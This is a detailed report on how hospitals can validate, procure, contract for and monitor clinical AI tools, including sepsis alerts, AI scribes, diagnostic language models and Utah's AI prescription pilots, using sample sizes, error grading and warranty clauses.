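*Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) found that 65% of US hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested models for accuracy on their own data and 44% had tested them for bias, as Healthcare Dive reports. Hospitals that used their record vendor's models were less likely to test them locally than hospitals that built their own, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias*. Hospitals that use a vendor's model also know less about how it works.

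In the 2024 federal figures, 71% of hospitals using AI had tested all or most of their models for accuracy, up from 63% a year earlier, and 57% had tested for bias, up from 44%. But Chang and colleagues found that accuracy testing rose only in hospitals that belong to larger systems, from 66% to 76%. In independent hospitals, it fell from 44% to 41%.

Even the higher figures may make hospitals' testing look better than it is. The survey asked about tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital could count a test done elsewhere in its system. It didn't ask how many patients the test included or whether anyone had set pass criteria.

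A small survey suggests that hospitals' testing of AI tools varies in quality. UPMC's *Validation and Trust* (2026) surveyed just over two dozen health system leaders, and 92% said they evaluate outside companies' AI before using it. Some followed formal protocols, while others relied on limited pilots or informal checks. Only 44% had a dedicated place to run tests.

*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 frameworks for governing AI. Of these, 18 call for validation or evaluation, but 17 scored 3 or less out of 7 for how practical they were to carry out. Hospitals also face obstacles that a better framework wouldn't fix. Nong and colleagues attribute the lack of testing partly to cost, missing technical skills and the absence of any financial reward, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals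 don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

### Repeating the test

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues argue in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation* (2023) that each hospital should test a tool on its own data before launch and keep testing it afterward, because a tool that works elsewhere may not work there or may stop working later. McCradden, London and colleagues also argue for local evaluation in *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (2025). Their co-authors include Karandeep Singh, who helped test Epic's first sepsis model, and Mark Sendak of the Health AI Partnership.

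The evidence from kidney scans and sepsis supports repeated local tests, but not as a replacement for external validation, because some hospitals have too few patients to rely on local tests alone.

Repeated tests, like the first, are limited by the number of cases. The invented hospital has 246 sepsis cases a year, or about 20 a month, so a monthly sensitivity figure has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. Each month the hospital can usefully check the number of alerts, the share of missing inputs and the average score. It should measure sensitivity again once a year, and sooner if the vendor updates the model or the hospital changes its record software or scanners.

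Testing also gets harder once clinicians can see the alerts. If an alert leads to early treatment and the patient never becomes septic, the alert looks false. One solution is to hide a random share of alerts and compare patients whose alerts were hidden with those whose alerts were shown. Stanford's software has a function for random assignment. A hospital can justify hiding alerts only while it is unsure whether they help.

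### What can a small hospital do?

A small test can reveal that a tool is very inaccurate, but it can't confirm that a tool is good. A rural hospital with 1,000 admissions a year, 20 of them with sepsis, would need 12 years to collect 246 cases. If the tool finds 16 of one year's 20, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 58% to 92%, which is too wide to show whether the tool reaches 80%. If it finds only 8, the interval runs from 22% to 61%, and the hospital can safely conclude that the tool falls short of 80%.

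The hospital can estimate the tool's sensitivity more precisely by combining its 20 cases with results from other hospitals. Suppose tests at similar hospitals found an average sensitivity of 80%, with a standard deviation between hospitals of 8 points, and the tool finds 12 of the 20 local cases (60%). Weighting each figure by its precision gives a combined estimate of about 73%, with an interval from roughly 60% to 86%. This works only if the other hospitals are similar to this one.

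Small hospitals can also test together. Ten hospitals might have 200 sepsis cases a year combined, and could share one analyst, one outcome definition and one set of chart reviewers. Each would still have to check its own data feed, because a broken laboratory connection at one site would barely change the pooled figure. Richwine and colleagues suggest that the federal Rural Health Transformation Program could help rural hospitals build capacity for AI. If so, a shared test would be a better use of the money than ten separate ones.

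An assurance laboratory is an outside organisation that tests tools for many buyers on patient data it holds. It could supply the large samples and statistical skill that small hospitals lack. UPMC, a health system based in Pittsburgh, has built a similar platform for itself, called Ahavi, to test other companies' models on de-identified records before using them. But even a careful test on Pittsburgh's records is only external validation for a hospital in rural Montana, because it doesn't show that the tool is accurate on that hospital's own patients. A laboratory that vendors pay also has a reason to favour them, so buyers should ask who chose the test patients and whether the laboratory publishes failures.

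Registries of local test results could do more for less money. If every hospital that tested a tool recorded the result, along with the tool's version and threshold and the outcome's prevalence and definition, a small hospital could look up results from similar hospitals, and analysts could calculate how much results vary between sites. Hospitals would have to report the tests a tool failed as well as those it passed. Some may hesitate, because a published failure could annoy a vendor they depend on or be used in a patient's lawsuit.

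For many small hospitals, the realistic choice is to have the vendor run the test. The vendor knows its software and has the staff, but it also wants to pass. The hospital can limit this conflict of interest by giving the vendor the inputs for every eligible patient and withholding the outcomes until the vendor has returned a score for each one. The hospital then compares the scores with the outcomes, using a plan that both sides agreed on beforehand. Someone at the hospital still has to review the charts, but for 20 cases and a sample of unflagged patients, that may take only a few days.

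## How do the requirements differ for tools built on language models?

A hospital can check a sepsis score against its charts, because each patient either developed sepsis or did not. Clinic notes drafted by a language model are harder to check, because many different notes of the same visit would be acceptable and a bad one can contain errors that nobody anticipated. Record summaries and tools that suggest diagnoses or treatments have the same problem. To test these products on its own patients, a hospital needs people to read the output and judge how much harm each error could do.

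### What changes when the output is text

A hospital can start by breaking the text into facts that are either right or wrong. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* did this with simulated interviews about patients' medicines, using a tool that worked from video as well as sound. The tool got 46 of 2,160 facts wrong, or 2%. In one case it recorded a prawn allergy as no known allergies, and in another it wrongly called a medicine slow-release. A single error rate counts both mistakes equally, so the hospital also has to grade errors by severity.

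A tool's error rate depends on what the tester counts as an error and whether the rate is per sentence or per note. *Beyond human ears* reports that published hallucination rates (how often a tool makes up a statement) of about 1% to 3% come from studies with different definitions, some of which include omissions. If a tool makes up 1% of its sentences, independently of one another, about 18% of its 20-sentence notes will contain at least one hallucination (1 − 0.99²⁰), and a vendor could honestly advertise either number.

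The output can also vary between runs, because language models usually generate each word partly at random. Given the same recording twice, a tool may write the correct dose in one draft and the wrong dose in the other. If a serious error appears in one run out of five on average, a test that runs the case once has an 80% chance of missing it. Running the case five times lowers that chance to 33%.

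Many vendors build their product on another company's language model, and they can replace that model without changing the product's name or screens. In *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds*, different models given the same instructions produced different notes. A hospital therefore needs notice when a vendor replaces the model, and a fixed set of cases on which to compare the old and new versions. Nilsen and colleagues add that people can use generative tools for purposes other than the original one. Testing a tool on clinic notes doesn't show whether it is accurate on referral letters.

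### How often do drafted notes contain serious errors?

In July and August 2024, 31 doctors at the University of California, Davis used a drafting tool for 7,545 clinic notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports how the doctors graded 356 of the drafts. They looked for four kinds of error and rated each from 0 (negligible risk) to 5 (serious and imminent risk of harm if nobody corrected it).

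| Error | Drafts affected | Errors graded 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Left out something the doctor would have included | 18.0% | 7 |
| Made something up | 11.5% | 9 |
| Misreported or misattributed something said in the visit | 9.3% | 5 |
| Might lead to unfair treatment of a vulnerable group | 1.1% | 2 |

Nineteen drafts (5.3%, 95% confidence interval about 3% to 8%) had at least one error graded 4 or 5, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes. If the graded drafts were typical, about 400 of the 7,545 had an error this serious before the doctor edited them.

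That rate depends heavily on which grades the doctors counted as serious. They did not count grade 3, which they gave to a draft that wrongly listed a patient as taking methadone, an opioid that interacts dangerously with many drugs. Including grade 3 would raise the number of serious errors from 23 to 59.

Each doctor graded drafts of their own visits, usually within a few hours, and nobody graded them a second time. A doctor who has forgotten a detail can't notice that the draft left it out, so the true rate of omissions may be higher. The doctors had also volunteered for the pilot, and most graded fewer drafts than the researchers had asked for.

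Doctors are supposed to correct drafts before signing them. Of the 960 notes for which the vendor supplied figures, they left 15% unedited. Many of those drafts may have needed no changes, but the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one doctor to 69.3% for another. A hospital should therefore grade some signed notes as well as drafts, because the next doctor reads the signed note.

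Other products have similar faults. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six tools for primary care and found omissions in all of them. But notes written by people also contain errors. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* describes a comparison across 710 emergency visits in which notes from Abridge, an AI scribe, were about as good as those of human scribes. A fair test therefore includes some of the hospital's existing notes, graded on the same scale by people who don't know which notes came from the tool.

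### Which patients and clinics get worse notes?

Most drafting tools turn speech into text before a language model writes the note, so a transcription error can end up in the chart inside a fluent sentence. *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition* cites an earlier evaluation in which software got 7.4% of words wrong, compared with 0.4% for professional transcription. Newer software may well do better. The review also reports that systems got wrong or missed more than 94% of "yes/no" cues, such as a murmured "mm-hm", which may be a patient's only answer to a question about chest pain.

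Specialist vocabulary and languages other than English cause further errors. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch heart clinic where Epic's drafting tool changed the stomach medicine pantoprazole to "plantenzorg", Dutch for "plant care". Any doctor would spot that mistake, but a more dangerous draft advised a patient to continue chemotherapy when the patient had only described a history of cancer. The clinic still found the tool worthwhile, and its first evaluation showed that documentation time per visit fell by about 30%.

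Accuracy can also differ by race. *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on nursing documentation, cites a test of four speech-recognition systems on recordings of US home-care visits. All four did significantly worse for Black patients than for White patients, especially with emotional and social language. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* cites an earlier study that found twice the error rate for Black speakers. Both studies measured transcripts, so they don't show how many of the extra errors reach the notes. A language model may correct a misheard word from context or replace it with something plausible but wrong.

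The doctors at UC Davis flagged possible bias in only four drafts, but their method could hardly have detected this kind of inequality, because a doctor who reads one draft at a time can't see that one group's notes have more omissions than another's. The hospital has to count errors separately for each group.

Interpreters add another source of error. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two drafting tools on simulated visits containing 20 scripted interpreter mistakes. One tool carried 11 of the mistakes into its notes and the other carried 12. The tools repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 mistakes that misreported the patient's words, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 that misreported the clinician's, probably because the clinician's original words were also on the recording. A hospital that tested only visits in English would miss this weakness.

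### Medical questions with the right answer removed

Vendors of tools that suggest diagnoses or treatments often cite scores on medical exams, but these scores no longer distinguish the leading models. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, GPT-5, Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 95.6% and 97.2% on Japan's national medical exam, with no significant differences between them.

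A high score may also depend on the form of the questions. In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) took multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a standard medical test, and replaced the correct answer in each with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that this was now the right choice in 68 questions. The researchers then gave six models both versions and asked them to reason step by step.

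| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 43% |

The other three models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, each lost 26 to 37 percentage points. Bedi and colleagues interpret the drops as a sign that the models relied partly on familiar answer patterns instead of reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, which lost the least, were the two models designed to reason at length before answering.

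The altered questions may be harder, though. A model can often answer the original by picking the most plausible option, but to choose "None of the other answers" it has to reject every alternative. The study tested no doctors, who might also do worse on such questions. The tests date from March and April 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models, so the percentages don't apply to a tool on sale in December 2026.

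Later studies that changed the questions in other ways have had mixed results. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, published in September 2026, compared published questions with new ones written by experts, in two languages. The models scored close to 100% on both sets in both languages, so memorising the published questions can't explain their success. Their errors clustered in questions about probability and in areas where the science was changing.

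*Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, from June 2026, tested six models three times on 1,273 MedQA cases. Presenting a case as a conversation instead of a single block of text changed accuracy by at most 6 points, but accuracy fell markedly in all six models when the simulated patient voiced biased beliefs. A real patient might similarly insist that chest pain is only indigestion. Such beliefs are a more realistic challenge than a strange answer option, and a hospital can include them in its own test.

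### Simulated cases and live care

The strongest recent results come from simulations. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents act as a panel of doctors. They question a simulated patient, order tests and revise the diagnosis as results arrive. The study tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports the results.

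| | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult published cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

The lead is large and held on more ordinary cases, but the physicians were generalists working alone, and a hospital would normally send the hardest cases to specialists. Simulated cases also come with a known diagnosis and a clear answer to each question, while real patients may be confused or leave before the test results arrive. The study measured diagnoses, so it can't show whether patients would be better off.

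According to a Ukrainian news report on the study (Sizov, 2026), much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models. The best results came from using GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system and physicians will independently assess the same patients.

There is less evidence from real patients, and it is less favorable. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* cites a large study in which earlier models had limited success in recommending care for real emergency patients. In Utah, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled prescription renewal requests since early 2026. Before the launch, its recommendations matched doctors' in more than 99% of cases, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions*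 (2026). In the first five months of use, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

The two Doctronic figures may cover different kinds of decisions, so the gap between them isn't a reliable measure of decline. The sample was also small, and the doctors worked for Doctronic. But a hospital that expected doctors to reject one renewal in a hundred would have been badly unprepared for them to reject nine in a hundred.

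### A purchase test, step by step

Suppose a hospital wants a note-drafting tool for clinics with 50,000 visits a year. It first records about 300 visits, with the patients' consent, from as many clinicians as possible. The recordings should cover each specialty that will use the tool, the languages and accents common among its patients, visits with an interpreter, and noisy rooms. If the hospital deliberately over-represents interpreted visits, it can weight the results to match its normal mix. *Beyond Time Saved*, an article that proposes a framework for evaluating AI documentation, reports that most evaluations have covered English-speaking patients in straightforward visits, so published evidence can't replace these recordings.

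A clinician then listens to each recording and, before seeing the draft, lists the facts that the note must contain. The vendor's software has to process the recordings, but the vendor should not receive these lists or train on the recordings. Otherwise, the hospital can't use the same cases to test the next version.

For record summaries, the cases are real charts, and a clinician lists what the next doctor needs to know. The charts should include some traps, such as a drug stopped last month that still appears in a dozen older notes. For a tool that suggests diagnoses, the hospital can use past patients whose final diagnosis is known and give the tool only the information available when the doctor had to decide.

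Next, the hospital writes a scoring guide. The UC Davis scale of 0 to 5 is a reasonable model, but the hospital should add local examples of each grade and specify which grades count as serious. The clinicians should decide how to grade cases like the methadone error before they see any results.

As with sepsis charts, two clinicians grade each draft separately and a third settles disagreements, but here they also have the recording. The percentage of drafts on which the first two agree can mislead, because most drafts have no serious error. Suppose both clinicians flag a serious error in the same 10 of 300 drafts, each flags 5 more drafts that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 280. They agree on 290 drafts, or 97%, but on only half of the 20 drafts that either of them flagged.

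Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each clinician flagged 5% of drafts, so by chance they would agree on 90.5% of them (0.05² + 0.95²). They actually agreed on 96.7%, which gives a kappa of (0.967 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If kappa is low, the hospital should clarify the scoring guide and have the clinicians grade again.

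To measure how consistent the tool is, the hospital then runs it repeatedly on some of the recordings, perhaps five times on each of 50, and counts how many recordings have a serious error in some runs but not others. These repeats don't replace new visits, because running the tool three times on 100 visits gives less information than running it once on 300 different visits.

Finally, the hospital alters some cases. A new accent, a brand name in place of a generic one, or the same symptoms in a different order should not change the facts in the note. Other changes should alter the output, so a penicillin allergy added to the case should appear in the note. For a diagnosis tool, the hospital can add a patient's mistaken belief or, if the tool chooses from a list, remove the right answer. The hospital should report how often a change introduced a serious error, and grade the unaltered cases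 separately.

At 15 minutes a draft, two clinicians need a total of 150 hours to grade 300 drafts. Doctors at UC Davis filled in their grading form in a median of 38 seconds, but they were grading from memory. A hospital can save time by using one grader for most drafts and two for a random sample, as long as the two graders agree well on the sample.

### What 300 clean notes can prove

Suppose the graders find no serious errors in 300 notes. The true rate could still be above zero. If a serious error occurs in a proportion p of notes, independently, the chance of seeing none in n notes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result is the one that would produce it only 5% of the time:

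(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If a hospital checks 300 of the tool's draft notes and finds no serious errors, the statistical rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the share of notes with a serious error at about 3/300, or 1%. In clinics with 50,000 visits a year, that would allow up to 500 notes with a serious error before editing. To lower the limit to 0.1%, the hospital would need to check 3,000 notes and find no serious errors.

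The upper limit rises from 1% to about 1.6% if graders find one serious error in 300 notes, and to about 2.1% if they find two. The rule assumes that graders catch every serious error. If they catch only 80%, the upper limit after finding none is 1.25% instead of 1%. And if the 300 notes come from only three doctors, they are weak evidence of how well the tool will work with other doctors' speech or habits.

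Finding no serious errors in 300 drafts would still be useful. At the rate UC Davis found, about 16 of them would contain one, so a tool that produced none would almost certainly have a lower rate. A 1% rate of serious errors may be tolerable in drafts that doctors read carefully, but not in instructions that go straight to patients.

### Checking an AI grader

Grading 3,000 notes twice would take 1,500 hours, so a hospital or vendor may want to use another language model instead. That model is itself a diagnostic tool, and the hospital has to measure its sensitivity and specificity against clinicians' grades.

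Suppose the AI grader flags 54 of 60 drafts in which clinicians have found serious errors, and 5% of acceptable drafts. Its sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from 80% to 95%. If the hospital uses it on 5,000 drafts, 2% of which have serious errors, it will flag about 90 of the 100 drafts with serious errors and 245 acceptable ones. Clinicians can read those 335 drafts instead of all 5,000. As in a chart review, they should also read a random sample of the unflagged drafts.

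If the hospital has fewer than 60 real errors, it can insert made-up errors into good drafts. These may be easier to detect than the tool's own mistakes, so the test should include as many real errors as possible. The hospital also needs to repeat the check when the grader's underlying model changes.

Grading notes with a model from a different company may help less than expected. The genetics study found that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. The study tested exam answers rather than notes, but a grader that shares the drafting model's misunderstanding would approve the resulting error.

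### Staged release in Utah

Even a good purchase test leaves some risk, which a hospital can limit by releasing the tool in stages. A pilot in Utah is an example, although it involves an app for the public, not a hospital. Since October 2026, software from Nolla Health has been issuing first prescriptions for acne to adults. It uses photographs of the face and a questionnaire to choose among preapproved topical treatments. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the pilot's three stages.

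| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or escalation |

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes more frequent checks, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

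These conditions are clear, and the vendor can't declare success on its own. But 100 patients are too few to establish much. If physicians agree with 95 of 100 prescriptions, the 95% confidence interval runs from 89% to 98%. If none of the 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, by the rule of three. That uncertainty is probably acceptable for acne creams, which seldom cause serious harm, but not for blood thinners.

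Agreement may also overstate accuracy, because the physicians see the AI's choice before they give their own opinion. They may approve a reasonable prescription that they wouldn't have written themselves. A hospital could have some physicians choose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice, as Microsoft plans to do for diagnoses in Boston.

The third stage can miss rare errors. If five prescriptions in a month are wrong and none causes a complaint or side effect, a 10% sample has only about a 41% chance of including at least one of them. A hospital could sample more heavily from risky cases and return to the previous stage if errors rise or the vendor replaces the model.

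State permission isn't evidence that the tool works. Utah's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) relaxes certain rules for 12 months and states that it does not endorse the technology. It also bars the company from disclaiming legal liability for physical or medical harm that the software's output causes. Utah can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot leaves open whether the software is a medical device that needs FDA review.

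## What should the contract say about acceptance, updates and failure?

Utah put its conditions for Nolla Health into a signed agreement, and a hospital has to do the same with its requirements for a vendor. A vendor's tender answers and sales promises may have no legal force if the signed contract leaves them out.

### What vendors usually offer

The best figures on AI vendors' terms come from TermScout, a company that rates technology contracts. Mack's *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law* uses them to compare a sample of AI contracts with ordinary contracts for online software.

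| Term | AI contracts | Online software contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Caps the vendor's liability | 88% | 81% |
| Warrants that the product matches its documentation | 17% | 42% |
| Commits the vendor to obeying all applicable laws | 17% | 36% |

The sample covers all industries, so hospitals' contracts may be better or worse. But two health lawyers at Foley & Lardner describe similar terms in the firm's *Aaron Maguregui and Jennifer Hennessy Assess HIPAA Risks of AI Scribes*. They have seen contracts for note-drafting tools with disclaimers "essentially eliminating liability for the vendor". *Regulating the drafting fiction* reports that Ontario's guidance on these tools advises buyers to be wary of a vendor that disclaims use in "high-risk contexts", since healthcare is usually high-risk.

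Two published documents can help a hospital ask for more. Appendix E of the Health Sector Coordinating Council's guide suggests wording for 17 clauses. The *Essential Checklist* from Epstein Becker Green, a US law firm, lists points to cover but doesn't suggest wording. Neither document covers all eight clauses below.

| Clause | Purpose | What it should specify | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
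| Disclosure as a warranty | The vendor answers for its test figures | The twelve test conditions, attached to the contract | Another clause says that earlier statements don't count |
| Payment after acceptance | The hospital can reject a tool that fails locally | The test, pass criteria, deadline and result of a failure | Going live counts as acceptance |
| Performance warranty | The tool stays good enough in use | Patients, outcome, threshold, measure, limit and remedy | The vendor chooses how to measure "accuracy" |
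| Version changes | No untested version affects care | Notice period, a test copy, and how long the old version stays available | Only "major" changes need notice, and the vendor decides which are major |
| Logs and scores | The hospital can check the tool and investigate harm | Every score, with its time, version and inputs | The vendor keeps only the scores that raised alerts |
| Publication | Other hospitals can learn from the test | A right to publish, after the vendor has had time to comment | Test results count as confidential |
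| Suspension, rollback and exit | The hospital can stop a harmful tool at once | Who decides, which version returns, what the hospital still owes | The hospital pays in full while the tool is off |
| Liability | Whoever caused the harm pays for it | Causes, cap and insurance | The cap is far below the cost of one injury |

### Acceptance before payment

Appendix E requires the vendor to provide its validation results and a description of its training data with each new version, but not to promise that they are true. A warranty adds that promise, so a false statement is a breach of contract even if the vendor believed it. For example, a hospital could claim against a vendor that wrongly stated that no test patient appeared in the training data.

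None of the 17 sample clauses makes payment depend on a local test. The wording on permitted uses also lets the vendor decide whether the tool goes live, since full use "requires Vendor's written approval following successful pilot validation". Under the guide, hospitals should compare local performance with the vendor's figures during installation and again once the tool is in use, but both checks come after they have signed the contract. The checklist includes defined testing requirements and suitable remedies, but doesn't mention payment.

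A hospital can sign the contract before the test and still protect itself, as long as most of the payment depends on the result. One fair split is to pay the vendor's installation costs upfront and the licence fee only after the tool passes. The vendor is then paid for installation even if the tool fails, and the hospital can afford to reject the tool.

### A warranty with numbers

Appendix E's sample performance warranty guarantees accuracy of "no less than [X%]", measured by a method that the parties fill in. If they measure only the share of predictions that are correct, a sepsis tool that never raises an alert could meet the warranty.

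The same clause gives the hospital money back only when the system is down. Under a 99.9% uptime guarantee, the hospital gets a 5% credit for an extra 43 minutes offline in a month, but no credit if the tool runs all year and misses half the sepsis cases. The checklist is better on this point because it recommends specific performance metrics instead of broad accuracy guarantees.

Below is a model clause for the invented hospital with 12,300 admissions a year, which its lawyers would need to adapt:

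> The vendor warrants that version 4.1 of its sepsis alert will find at least 75% of sepsis cases among adult inpatients at this hospital. The alert must come at a predicted risk of 10% or more, and before any sign of treatment. Sepsis means the Sepsis-3 definition, applied by two reviewers who cannot see the scores. Before launch, the hospital will test the tool on two years of past admissions, which include about 490 sepsis cases, and then run it silently for two months to check the live data. The tool passes if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 75% and nurses would get no more than five alerts a day. The licence fee is due when the tool passes. If it fails, the vendor has 90 days to correct it, and the hospital will retest it once on different patients. If it fails again, the hospital may end the contract and owes no licence fee. The hospital will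 repeat the test each year. If sensitivity is 6 percentage points below the acceptance result, both sides will investigate within 30 days. If it is 10 points below, the hospital may switch the tool off and stop paying until it passes again.

These details prevent later disputes. Without the limit on alerts, the vendor could meet the sensitivity target by lowering the threshold until the tool flagged almost everyone. Without the rule on timing, the vendor could count alerts for patients already on antibiotics as successes.

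Vendors can reasonably be asked to guarantee a rate, because a rate over hundreds of patients is measurable and the confidence interval allows for chance. Mack reports that vendors say they can't give rigid warranties because AI is probabilistic, but that is a good reason only for not guaranteeing individual predictions.

### When the vendor changes the software

An update can improve a tool's AUROC and still cause problems immediately. In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) ran two versions of a tuberculosis tool on X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had a positive laboratory test. The newer version had a higher AUROC (0.78 compared with 0.76), but it gave higher scores to both sick and healthy people.

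| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a laboratory test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

A clinic that installed the update and kept its old threshold would have sent 570 more people for testing and found 17 more cases. That is about 34 tests for each extra case, compared with about 6 per case before. Setting a new threshold removed the problem, but Codlin and colleagues say developers have given users little guidance on how their software changes between versions. Nearly everyone in the study had an X-ray that a radiologist had already called abnormal, so specificity would probably be higher in general screening.

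Under Appendix E, the vendor has to send release notes 30 days before an update and let the hospital try it in a test environment. The hospital can delay or reject an update that doesn't meet its validation criteria, and can return to the old version if the new one causes "performance degradation". The tuberculosis update might not have counted as degradation, since the vendor could have pointed to the higher AUROC. The checklist gives the hospital approval rights over "significant algorithm changes", but a vendor could make the same argument about that wording. A safer clause would cover any change that alters a patient's score.

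Neither document says how long a hospital may stay on the old version. Vendors can't maintain every version forever, but they could reasonably promise to support the old one for 12 months. If a vendor runs one shared version for all its customers, the hospital needs the right to switch the tool off without paying. Security patches are an exception, because waiting 30 days could leave patients' data exposed. The hospital can install those first and check the scores afterwards. The contract can apply the same terms to updates made under an FDA-approved change plan.

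### Logs, scores and the right to publish

Epstein Becker Green's *Alaap B. Shah Featured in PYMNTS on Building Defensible AI Governance* points out that developers often hold the logs and performance data a hospital would need to explain a failure. Under Appendix E, the hospital gets system logs during an incident and an audit on 30 days' notice, but not a routine copy of every score. Without the scores of patients who triggered no alert, staff can't investigate a missed case or work out a new threshold after an update.

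Appendix E's sample wording could keep a hospital from publishing its test results. It makes "performance benchmarks" confidential for a suggested five years after the contract ends, and the guide's list of contract terms includes confidentiality of test results. The exemption for reports to regulators doesn't cover journal articles or warnings to other hospitals. Under such a clause, the University of Michigan might have needed Epic's permission to publish its test of Epic's sepsis tool. The checklist doesn't mention publication. A hospital could give the vendor 30 days to correct factual errors and remove real trade secrets, with no power to veto the rest.

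### The acceptance result as a baseline

Under Appendix E, the vendor monitors the tool for drift and tells the hospital within 48 hours if performance falls by more than an agreed percentage "from baseline". The clause doesn't define the baseline. If it is the vendor's average across all its customers, a tool could fail at one hospital without triggering a notice. The vendor also can't measure sensitivity without the hospital's diagnoses.

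Appendix E at least lists changes in the input data, and in the link between inputs and outcomes, as causes of drift. The checklist calls for notice of "performance degradation" but doesn't mention distribution shift or a baseline. *Implementation readiness of artificial intelligence in in vitro fertilization* includes undefined monitoring duties and unenforceable performance guarantees among the reasons healthcare AI projects fail at procurement.

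The acceptance test provides the baseline, because it measured this version of the tool on this hospital's patients. Mahmood, Shukla-Dave and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, recommend recording two baselines, one on a reference dataset from the vendor and one on local patients. They also want manufacturers to state how far results may change after an upgrade.

A tool's measured sensitivity varies by chance from one test to the next. Suppose the tool passes with a sensitivity of 82% on 490 cases and finds 77% of 246 cases a year later. The margin of error on the difference is about 6 points, so this 5-point fall doesn't show that the tool got worse. If nothing had changed, a fall of 6 points or more would occur in about 2% of annual tests, and a fall of 10 points almost never. If the true sensitivity had dropped by 10 points, a 6-point limit would detect the drop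 nearly nine times out of ten. These figures assume that reviewers find every case. A hospital that reviews only a sample of charts needs wider limits.

Monthly alert counts give an earlier warning. The invented hospital's tool flags about 117 patients a month. If only chance affected the count, it would fall between about 96 and 138 in 19 months out of 20, so a month with 160 is worth investigating.

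Some events should trigger a review even before the tool's performance figures change. These include a new version of the tool or a new threshold, new record software, a new laboratory method, use on a new group of patients, new scanners and updates to scanner software. In a simulation in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, an update that sharpened the images caused a sudden, substantial change in the balance between sensitivity and specificity. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* found that new ultrasound software made two breast cancer models more accurate and a third less accurate. The AI vendor may not know about such an update, so the hospital's equipment staff have to report it.

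If the hospital keeps the acceptance cases, it can rerun them whenever performance falls to help separate the possible causes. The contract can specify in advance who deals with each cause.

| Cause | Evidence | Who should act |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor changed the software | The stored cases get different scores | The vendor corrects it or restores the old version |
| A data connection broke | Live inputs differ from the patient's chart | Whoever built the connection |
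| The hospital changed its equipment | The fall begins on the date of the change | The vendor if it had promised to support that equipment, otherwise the hospital |
| Patients or treatment changed | The stored scores and live inputs are unchanged, but sensitivity on new patients has fallen | Both try a new threshold or retraining, and the hospital may leave without penalty |
| Staff ignore the alerts | Scores and alerts are as accurate as before | The hospital |

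Several causes can coincide, so the contract also needs a way to settle disputes, such as an independent statistician whom both sides accept.

### Who may switch the tool off?

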